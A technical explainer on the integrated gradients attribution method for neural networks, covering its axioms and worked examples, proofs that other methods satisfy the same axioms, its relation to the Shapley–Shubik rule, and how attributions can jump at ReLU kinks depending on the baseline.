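# Integrated gradients: what its axioms do not guarantee

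## How integrated gradients works and what its axioms require

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network by dividing it among the features of the input. For a network that labels photographs, each pixel receives a number representing its share of the label's score. The standard account is *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, by the Google researchers Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017). They began with formal requirements, called axioms, that they thought any such method should meet, and designed integrated gradients to meet them. They applied it to tasks including object recognition, translation and grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina.

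Much of the trust in integrated gradients comes from those axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners commonly regard methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, two of the axioms, as more reliable than simpler ones, and use them in work on clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) still cites the "axiomatic guarantees" of integrated gradients as a reason to prefer it to simpler gradient methods.

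### From the gradient to the integrated gradient

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's share in a model's prediction. A linear model's output is a weighted sum, so each feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value. A deep network has no such coefficients, and the nearest equivalent is the gradient, a list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value therefore looks like a reasonable attribution.

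Calculating a feature's share also requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Most networks cannot process an input with a feature missing, so the user supplies a baseline, a reference input that represents absence. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. They recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, but the user chooses the baseline, and the choice can alter the result considerably.

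The plain gradient ignores the baseline, so it can miss a feature's effect even in a network with one input. One example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient assigns x nothing.

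The outputs of large networks flatten in the same way. In an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random ImageNet photographs from zero to normal. An image-recognition network's score for its preferred label levelled off for all thirty, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph of a reflex camera, the pixels with the steepest slopes lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out parts of those regions left the label unchanged and raised its score from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

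Integrated gradients avoids the flat region by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the points on this line are darkened copies of the photograph. At each point, ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and the integral averages these slopes. Multiplying the average by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the difference between the feature's input and baseline values, converts a change in output per unit into a total change. A feature with the same value in both gets zero, whatever its slope. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. The input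 differs from the baseline by 2, so x receives 1, the entire rise in the output.

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The user only has to call a standard gradient routine repeatedly, without modifying the network.

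A model with two features shows how the method splits credit. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. On the straight line from baseline to input, both features equal α, which goes from 0 to 1, so both slopes also equal α and average 1/2. Each feature changes by 1, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying the gradient at the input by the feature values would have given (1, 1), which sums to twice the change in output.

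The straight line is only one way to get from baseline to input. A path method uses some path γ that starts at x′ when α = 0 and ends at x when α = 1, and gives feature i the attribution

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the expression reduces to integrated gradients. Other paths give other answers. Suppose that x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0, and that x₂ rises only afterwards. The product remains 0 throughout the first stretch and gains everything during the second, so the attribution becomes (0, 1). Both paths are monotone, meaning that no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value.

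### The axioms

*Sensitivity(a)* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The flattening just described motivates the axiom, which the plain gradient violates. The solar-wind study overstates the axiom by describing it as covering any feature whose difference from the baseline changes the output, but integrated gradients does not guarantee every such feature a non-zero attribution. In an example from the 2017 paper, the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁ and none to x₂, even though resetting x₂ alone to 0 would take the output from 1 back to 0. This does not violate the axiom, because the input and the baseline differ in two features.

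*Implementation invariance* requires that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. A network often has more adjustable parameters than its task needs, so two training runs can end with different parameters and an identical function, and an explanation of the prediction should not depend on which run produced the network. Integrated gradients passes because the slopes belong to the function, however a programmer builds it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the prediction score backwards through the network layer by layer, fail. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with two small networks:

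- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input. When x₁ is at least 1, their inner expressions are equal, and when x₁ is smaller, both networks return 0. But at the input (3, 1), each of the two methods gives the networks different attributions.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. It works as a check on the accounting, and it matters most where people use the score as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. The proof is short. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output along the straight line. By the chain rule,

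g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). In the product example, the attributions sum to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is how much the output rose. The same argument works for every path method, so the attributions (0, 1) also sum to 1.

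The proof assumes that the slopes exist at almost every point of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that this can fail for max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers. The line between (0, 0) and (1, 1) runs along x₁ = x₂, where the function switches from one feature to the other, so the slopes do not exist and the attribution is undefined.

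For integrated gradients, Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, all the others get zero attribution, so the attribution of the one that differs must equal the full change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add that this inference holds for monotone path methods but not for attribution methods in general.

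*Linearity* requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their attributions. If a bank averages the scores of two credit models, for instance, each input's attribution should be the average of its attributions in the two models. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the more general reason that attribution forces a complicated function into the form of a sum, so it should at least preserve any sums the function already contains. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because taking slopes and integrating both preserve weighted sums.

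*Dummy*, which the 2017 paper calls Sensitivity(b), requires an attribution of zero for any feature the model does not depend on. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because the slope for such a feature is zero everywhere, so its integral is also zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a fairness audit. If the explanation gives a large attribution to a protected characteristic that the model does not use, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

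*Symmetry preservation* applies to features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the output. If two such features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. For the product x₁·x₂, the straight line gives 1/2 to each feature, while the path that raises x₁ first gives (0, 1) and breaks the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues used this property to single out the straight line among all paths, but later proofs corrected their uniqueness claim.

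*Affine scale invariance* is absent from the 2017 list. It requires attributions to stay the same if input, baseline and model are all converted to new units or a new zero point, as when a temperature changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Formally, let T replace xᵢ by c·xᵢ + d, with c not zero, and leave the other features alone. An attribution method A must then satisfy

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

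where F∘T⁻¹ is the model that first converts its input back to the old units and then applies F. Some earlier papers printed the conversion the wrong way round, as Lundstrom and colleagues note. The axiom comes from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide a joint bill, and so does the method: integrated gradients applies a rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already proved the property for a family of path methods that includes this rule.

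In the product example, suppose we replace x₁ with y = 10x₁ + 5. The model becomes ((y − 5)/10)·x₂, the baseline becomes (5, 0) and the input becomes (15, 1). The slope with respect to y is x₂/10, which averages 1/20 along the line. Multiplying this by the distance of 10 gives 1/2, as before. The result depends on moving the baseline from 0 to 5 along with the data. The axiom does not guarantee the same result if a user converts the data and the model but keeps a baseline of zero.

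### Why the argument started from axioms

Before 2017, researchers mostly judged attribution methods by experiment. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score falls, which should be a long way if the method is good. Sundararajan and colleagues ran a version of this test in 2016 on 150 images, removing the 5,000 top-ranked pixels, about a tenth of the total, from each. Removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients lowered the score more than removing those chosen by the plain gradient. But the researchers warned in the same paper that the altered images often look unnatural, so the score may fall only because the network was not trained on anything like them.

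Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. When the network uses the background, this test penalises a method for correctly showing that. In one of the 2017 examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated three possible causes of a strange result: unnatural test inputs, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method. Axioms avoid this problem because proving that a method satisfies them requires neither test images nor a trained network. But each axiom excludes only the fault it describes, such as dependence on how a programmer wrote the network. Faults that no axiom describes remain possible, so the argument does not support the paper's claim that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the method itself.

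The axioms do not guarantee four properties that a user might reasonably expect. They do not require input-shift invariance, so the attributions may change when someone adds a constant to all the data and adjusts the model to keep its predictions the same. Each axiom holds for whatever baseline the user picks, so the axioms do not limit how much an attribution depends on that choice. They also do not limit how much an attribution can change when the input barely changes. Finally, they do not make the attributions unique, because many other methods satisfy the same axioms and divide the same prediction differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), accordingly treats the baseline and the path as assumptions that a study should report alongside its results.

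## Proofs about how many methods satisfy the same axioms

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features. Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance do not settle the division either, as the product model x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) is enough to prove. Let x₁ rise steadily, so that it equals t as t runs from 0 to 1, while x₂ equals t^p for some positive number p. Since each feature's slope is the other's value, the attributions are

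- for x₁: ∫₀¹ t^p dt = 1/(p + 1)
- for x₂: ∫₀¹ t × p·t^(p−1) dt = p/(p + 1)

With p = 1 the path is the straight line and each feature gets 1/2. With p = 3 the split is (1/4, 3/4), and with p = 1/9 it is (9/10, 1/10). Every division into two positive shares corresponds to some p, and the paths that raise one feature at a time give (0, 1) and (1, 0). Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, explain this by drawing the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve is the attribution of x₁ and the area above it is the attribution of x₂, so the two areas fill the square whatever the shape of the curve.

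For any model, baseline and input, we can use the same kind of path, moving x₂ with exponent p and every other feature at a constant rate. Each p defines an attribution method that satisfies all four axioms. The proofs for integrated gradients still apply because they require only a path chosen independently of the model. Affine scale invariance also holds because the path keeps its shape when the units change. Of the axioms introduced so far, only symmetry preservation rules out values of p other than 1.

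### The uniqueness claims of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues knew that different paths give different attributions, and they argued for the straight line with two claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

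Even without the claim about symmetry, the claim about path methods would be important. If it were true, anyone who accepted the four axioms would have to use a path method. The 2017 paper does not prove it but credits it to *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing*, a 2004 economics paper by Eric Friedman.

In Friedman's setting, several agents place demands on a shared service, a function F gives the total cost of meeting the demands, and a rule divides that cost among the agents. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate his theorem, a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods, with weights that may depend on the demands but not on the cost function. The theorem has to include averages because the average of two methods that satisfy these axioms also satisfies them.

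Sundararajan and colleagues justified the transfer to neural networks by treating cost sharing as the same mathematical problem as attribution with a baseline of zero, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that the two are not quite the same. Friedman considers only cost functions that never decrease, because a larger demand cannot make the service cheaper, and only shares that are never negative, because no agent should be paid for making demands. Neither restriction makes sense for a network. Brightening a pixel can lower the score for a label, and if the score is lower at the input than at the baseline, completeness requires at least one attribution to be negative. Once negative attributions are allowed, methods that Friedman's restrictions excluded become possible.

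Their counterexample uses the product x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path takes a detour along three sides of the unit square:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), only x₂ moves. Its slope equals x₁, which is 0, so nothing accrues.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), only x₁ moves. Its slope equals x₂, which is 1, so x₁ gains 1.
3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ moves back down. Its slope is now 1, so x₂ loses 1.

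The attribution is (1, −1), which sums to zero as completeness requires, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path. A monotone path keeps x₂ at 0, since x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input. The output then stays at 0 along the whole path, and both features get 0. Every average of monotone path methods therefore gives (0, 0) as well. The detour satisfies the four axioms but is not such an average, so it is a counterexample to the 2017 claim if that claim is read as Friedman's theorem.

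Sensitivity(a) excludes this particular path. If the model is x₁·x₂ − x₁ and only x₁ differs from its baseline value, the output falls from 0 to −1, yet the detour attributes nothing to x₁ and the whole −1 to x₂. Lundstrom and colleagues give another path that does satisfy Sensitivity(a). It goes once around the box between baseline and input and then follows the diagonal. When only one feature differs, the box shrinks to a line and that feature gets the entire change. Because the loop stretches with the box, the method also satisfies affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues use it to refute a similar uniqueness claim that Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan made in 2020 with that axiom added. For x₁·x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the method gives (−2/3, 5/3), while integrated gradients gives (1/3, 2/3).

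More loops make the attributions more extreme, without limit. If the path circles the unit square clockwise n times before taking the diagonal, the attributions for the product model are (1/2 + n, 1/2 − n). With ten loops, they are 10.5 and −9.5, although the output rises by only 1.

### How non-decreasing positivity repairs the theorem

In all these examples, a feature gets a negative attribution although the model's output never falls on the way from baseline to input. Lundstrom and colleagues ruled this out with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. They then proved a version of the 2017 claim for models with continuous slopes. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

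The proof converts the network's problem into one that Friedman's theorem covers. It first shifts and reflects the features so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative. The model may still decrease in places, but its slopes have a lowest value on a bounded region. If no slope is below −5, for example, adding 5 times each feature produces a function that never decreases. Non-decreasing positivity guarantees that this function's attributions are non-negative, so Friedman's theorem expresses them as an average over monotone paths. The added part is linear, so completeness, linearity and dummy determine its attributions, and the proof uses linearity to subtract them. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to networks with ReLU and max components, provided the paths do not run along the places where the slopes jump.

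The new axiom is easy to accept for input features, because a negative attribution is hard to interpret when moving each feature towards its input value can only raise the score. The axiom is less obvious for internal neurons. As the input features move steadily from baseline to input, a neuron's value may go up and down, and an established technique called conductance credits the neuron by integrating along that route. Lundstrom and colleagues cite conductance as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful.

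They also conjectured that a weaker version of the 2017 claim holds without the new axiom. In that version, every method that satisfies the original four axioms is a weighted average of path methods, monotone or not, whose paths have some maximum length. The limit is necessary because averages over longer and longer loops may have no finite value.

The conjecture is false for models that can be differentiated twice. One counterexample starts with integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) and uses the mixed second derivative M = ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at the baseline, which measures how fast the slope for x₁ changes as x₂ changes. It adds M to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts M from that of x₂. The sum is unchanged, so completeness holds. Linearity holds because differentiation preserves weighted sums. Implementation invariance holds because M depends only on the function, not on how the model is implemented.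 If the model ignores either feature, M is zero, so dummy also holds.

Now let the model be x₁·sin(k·x₂). Its slope with respect to x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so paths of length at most L cannot give x₁ an attribution above L. But M equals k, which can be arbitrarily large, so no average of path methods with bounded length can match it. The four axioms therefore allow methods that do not come from such paths. The construction does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, which have no second derivative where they bend.

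### Why symmetry does not single out the straight line

The 2017 claim about symmetry fails even among single monotone paths. Lerma and Lucas showed that if two features start at equal values and end at equal values, a strictly monotone path preserves their symmetry exactly when it keeps them equal all the way. If they start or end at different values, the axiom does not apply to them, and the path need not be straight.

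Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example of a path that exploits this freedom:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value at a pace set by an exponent, which depends on the distance between the two. Two features with the same baseline and input values have the same exponent, so they move together and the method preserves symmetry. The path curves when features cover different distances, because their exponents differ.

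For the product x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.5), the exponents are 1 and 0.25, so x₁ equals t and x₂ equals 0.5·t^0.25. The attributions are

- for x₁: ∫₀¹ 0.5·t^0.25 dt = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4
- for x₂: ∫₀¹ t × 0.125·t^(−0.75) dt = 0.125/1.25 = 0.1

Integrated gradients assigns 0.25 each to x₁ and x₂, while the other method assigns 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. Both results sum to the output of 0.5, and both methods satisfy every axiom in the 2017 argument.

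A stronger symmetry axiom still does not single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered an axiom requiring that if two interchangeable features swap values in both the input and the baseline, their attributions swap too. They found a path method that satisfies this axiom but differs from integrated gradients. It follows the straight line from baseline to input except in two mirror-image cases: from (1, 0) to (2, 1) it raises x₁ first, and from (0, 1) to (1, 2) it raises x₂ first. For the product model x₁x₂, this method gives attributions of (0, 2) and (2, 0), which swap as the axiom requires, while integrated gradients gives (1/2, 3/2) and (3/2, 1/2).

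Lerma and Lucas called their own counterexample artificial and saw no reason to use a curved path without a justification. Defaulting to the straight line is sensible, but the argument for it is simplicity, which is not one of the axioms.

### Paths that depend on the model

One reason to use a curved path is that slopes along the straight line can fluctuate sharply, which makes the attributions noisy. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore use the model's behaviour to choose the path. They prove that their method preserves symmetry. If two interchangeable features have equal values at every point of the path, their slopes and rates of change are also equal throughout, and so are their attributions.

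However, a path that depends on the model generally breaks linearity. For example, a simplified rule for two features starts at the baseline (0, 0), raises the feature with the smaller slope there to 1, and then raises the other.

- For x₁·x₂ + x₁, the slopes at the baseline are 1 and 0, so x₂ goes first. The product gains its value only when x₁ moves, and the attribution is (2, 0).
- For 2x₂, any path gives (0, 2).
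- For the sum of the two models, x₁·x₂ + x₁ + 2x₂, the slopes are 1 and 2, so x₁ goes first. Now x₂ gets the credit for the product, and the attribution is (1, 3).

Linearity requires attributions of (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). The added term does not involve x₁, yet it halves the attribution of x₁.

Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, under linearity and dummy, a feature's attribution can depend only on the baseline, the input and the model's slopes for that feature. If two models have the same slope for x₁ everywhere, their difference does not depend on x₁. Dummy then gives x₁ zero attribution for the difference, so by linearity x₁ has the same attribution in both models. A method that chooses its path by comparing slopes across features also uses the slopes for other features, so in general it cannot guarantee linearity.

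### Averages over paths and the Shapley value

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that other methods satisfy the same axioms if a method may average over several paths. The best known is a cost-sharing rule from Shapley and Shubik (1971), which extends the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

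For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the features can move from baseline to input in two orders. If x₁ moves first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets the whole increase of 1. If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets it. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley–Shubik result, (1/2, 1/2), whereas integrated gradients gives (1, 0). There is a case for each answer, since x₁ alone limits the output but both features are necessary for it. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between them "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi return to the example with input (5, 1) and print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Shapley–Shubik result, but this is an error, since their own definition again gives 1/2 each.

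The Shapley–Shubik rule satisfies every axiom introduced so far that integrated gradients satisfies, including symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. So does any fixed mixture of the two methods. Each weight w between 0 and 1 on integrated gradients gives a different method that satisfies all these axioms. In the minimum example, the mixture gives ((1 + w)/2, (1 − w)/2), so x₁ can receive any share from one half to the whole, depending on w.

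Shapley–Shubik and integrated gradients are the two ends of a sequence of methods. Sundararajan and Najmi describe dividing each feature's change into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. The axioms do not specify m. With m = 1, the result is Shapley–Shubik. As m grows, the random staircase paths concentrate around the diagonal, and the result approaches integrated gradients for smooth models. For the minimum example, m = 2 has six equally likely staircases and gives (2/3, 1/3).

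The straight line has practical advantages for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that switching them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The intermediate images are also patchworks of original and baseline pixels, unlike anything in the training data. The straight line avoids these mixtures. These are good reasons to choose integrated gradients for images, but they concern computation and realism, and they are much weaker for small tables of data. Sundararajan and Najmi use a diabetes model with ten features as a test case. For a model of that size, 1,024 runs cover every combination of baseline and input values and give the exact Shapley–Shubik result.

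### Extra axioms that restore uniqueness

A mathematician can always recover uniqueness by adding requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several such results, which fall into four groups.

| Methods considered | Requirements that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality |
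| All attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods with a baseline, for models that power series describe | A fixed rule for products of powers, and continuity under approximation by polynomials |

The result for single paths uses the most familiar axioms, affine scale invariance and symmetry. Affine scale invariance eliminates the path with the squared exponent, because its exponents depend on the units. If we measure x₂ in units half as large, its value becomes 1 instead of 0.5 and the model becomes x₁·x₂/2. Both exponents are now 1, and the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), although the prediction is the same. Few users would accept attributions that change with the units. More generally, affine scale invariance requires every path to be a stretched copy of the one from all zeros to all ones.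 On that path, any two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, so symmetry forces them to move together, and the path must be the diagonal.

A user has good reason to accept both axioms, but the conclusion also depends on the restriction to one path. Shapley–Shubik satisfies both axioms, and only the restriction excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say they look at single paths because these take little computation.

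Proportionality is a substantive principle that replaces that restriction. It requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. The idea comes from investment, where each investor's payout should be proportional to their stake if the return depends only on the total invested. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at the input (5, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Sundararajan and Najmi calculate 170 and 46 for Shapley–Shubik.

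Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. But when combined with affine scale invariance, it also covers models that depend on a weighted sum, such as logistic regression. For these models, it requires attributions proportional to coefficient times value, which is how practitioners already read linear models.

But proportionality conflicts with another reasonable principle, demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated gradients violates this for min(x₁, x₂). Raising x₁ from 1 to 4 while x₂ stays at 3 increases the output from 1 to 3, but the attribution of x₁ drops from 1 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller value. Under Shapley–Shubik, it rises from 1/2 to 3/2. Sundararajan and Najmi derive both methods from nearly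 the same list of axioms, using proportionality to get integrated gradients and demand monotonicity to get Shapley–Shubik. Their derivation had the same gap as the 2017 claim about path methods, and Lundstrom and colleagues closed it with non-decreasing positivity. A user who wants a unique method therefore has to decide which of the two principles to give up.

Symmetric monotonicity compares features by attribution per unit of change, which is a feature's attribution divided by the distance between its baseline and input values. If one feature's slope in one model is never larger than another feature's slope in a second model, its attribution per unit must not be larger either. A feature that does not differ from its baseline value must get zero. Symmetric monotonicity largely includes proportionality. In the cube example, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are identical everywhere, so their attributions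 per unit must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 36 per unit to each, while Shapley–Shubik violates this requirement by giving 34 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Comparing features per unit is natural for pixels, which share a brightness scale. When one feature is an age in years and another an income in dollars, a user has little basis for judging whether the requirement is reasonable. For networks with ReLU components, the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity or a modified form of symmetric monotonicity that works where slopes jump.

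The rule for products of powers is the least independent of integrated gradients. In a product such as x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, it gives each feature a share in proportion to its exponent, so at the input (2, 2) with baseline zero, x₁ receives 100/101 of the output. Polynomials can approximate the smooth models as closely as we like, so continuity extends the rule to all of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this division equitable and the equal split under Shapley–Shubik naive. But the equal split also has a rationale, since setting either feature to zero removes the entire output. The rule only describes how integrated gradients treats products of powers, so it gives someone who doubts the method no separate reason to accept it.

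Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and point out that economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property. They take the additional axioms to indicate the contexts in which integrated gradients is preferable.

### The argument from changes of coordinates

Researchers who study the inside of networks defend the straight line differently. They apply integrated gradients to the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. This list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and we can describe the same point with different axes. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, rotating them should not change the path that an attribution method uses.

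This requirement selects the straight line from among the monotone paths. We can choose axes so that one of them points directly from the baseline to the input. The baseline and input then have the same value along every other axis, so a monotone path cannot move in those directions and must follow the line between the two points. If the method must use the same path whatever the axes, it must follow that line in the original coordinates too. The argument also excludes Shapley–Shubik, because the edges it follows change whenever the axes rotate. Affine scale invariance cannot select the line because it only allows changes to one feature at a time and never mixes features.

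Where the axes are arbitrary, this is a better reason for the straight line than symmetry preservation. It explains why the path should be straight even when the features have different values, and it does not depend on how much computation a method needs. But it considers only monotone paths, which requires non-decreasing positivity or an equivalent assumption. It also makes only the path independent of the axes, and the attributions still depend on them. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first one points at the input, the same method gives (1, 0).

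The premise also fails for many uses of the method. Users want explanations in terms of meaningful units such as pixels, words or a patient's blood pressure, so they have no reason to require consistency under rotations that blend age with blood pressure. Even inside a network the axes are not always arbitrary, because a ReLU acts separately on each of the original coordinates, which sets them apart from rotated ones. The argument also takes the baseline as given. Each baseline has its own straight line to the input, and rotating the axes gives no reason to prefer one of these lines.

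## Proofs about how far attributions can jump when the input barely moves

None of the axioms in the 2017 argument compares the attributions for two neighbouring inputs to the same model. If someone brightens a few pixels imperceptibly and the model's score stays the same, the individual attributions may still change considerably.

Lipschitz continuity would prevent such jumps. It sets a fixed limit, the Lipschitz constant, on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. The function 3x has a constant of 3. Between 0 and 1, x² has a constant of 2, because its slope never exceeds 2 there. The square root has no such constant near zero. A step from 0 to 0.0001 raises it by 0.01, which is 100 times the step, and shorter steps from 0 give even higher ratios. Lipschitz continuity is therefore stricter than ordinary continuity, which the square root satisfies because it never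 jumps. For an attribution method, the output is the list of attributions, and the baseline stays fixed while the input moves.

### How a kink produces a jump

Lundstrom and colleagues proved that integrated gradients can fail this requirement when a network contains ReLU or max components. Their example is |x₁ − x₂|, the gap between two features, which a network can compute as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The baseline is (0, 0). For a small positive number ε, they compare two inputs that lie a distance of ε apart and have the same output, ε/2:

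- At (1, 1 + ε/2), x₂ is the larger feature, and it is also the larger one all along the path. The function there is x₂ − x₁, with slopes −1 and 1, so the attributions are (−1, 1 + ε/2).
- At (1, 1 − ε/2), x₁ is the larger feature all along the path. The function there is x₁ − x₂, with slopes 1 and −1, so the attributions are (1, −1 + ε/2).

The paper's appendix gives the attribution of x₁ with the opposite sign in both cases, but this does not affect the proof. Both pairs of attributions add up to ε/2, as completeness requires.

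If ε is 0.01, moving x₂ from 1.005 to 0.995 leaves the output at 0.005 but changes the attributions from (−1, 1.005) to (1, −0.995). Each attribution changes by 2, which is 200 times the distance between the inputs. The change stays at 2 however small ε is, so this ratio has no upper limit. But the model's output never changes by more than √2 (about 1.41) times the distance between the inputs.

The jump occurs because the model has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂, and the two straight paths run along opposite sides of it for their whole length. Averaging the slopes along a path normally reduces the influence of any single point, but it has no effect here because the slopes everywhere on one path are the opposite of those on the other. At (1, 1) the path follows the kink, so the attribution is undefined.

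*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same effect with a two-feature ReLU network whose output forms a ridge. The straight paths from the baseline to two nearby inputs on either side of the ridge can pass through very different slopes.

### Why a zero baseline can be the worst choice

A straight path can follow a straight kink only if it starts on the line that contains the kink. Moving the baseline in the gap example from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0) takes it off that line, which removes the jump. If the input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ at 1 or just below, x₁ starts larger than x₂ and stays at least as large along the whole path. The function's slope in x₁ is therefore 1, and the attribution to x₁ is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

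If x₂ ends above 1, the path crosses the kink after a fraction t* = 0.1/(x₂ − 0.9) of its length. The slope for x₁ is 1 before the crossing and −1 after it, so the attribution is 0.9 × (2t* − 1). At x₂ = 1.1 the path crosses the kink halfway, so the two halves cancel and the attribution is 0.

The jump is now a steep slope. The attribution of x₁ falls from 0.9 to 0 as x₂ goes from 1 to 1.1, an average of 9 per unit. Just above x₂ = 1 it falls by 18 per unit, and with a baseline of (0.01, 0) that rate would be 198. The same reasoning applies to any network with finitely many ReLU components and a limited range of inputs. If the baseline lies off every line or plane that contains a kink, the crossing points move gradually and the attributions are Lipschitz continuous. But the Lipschitz constant can be very large if the baseline is close to one of those lines or planes.

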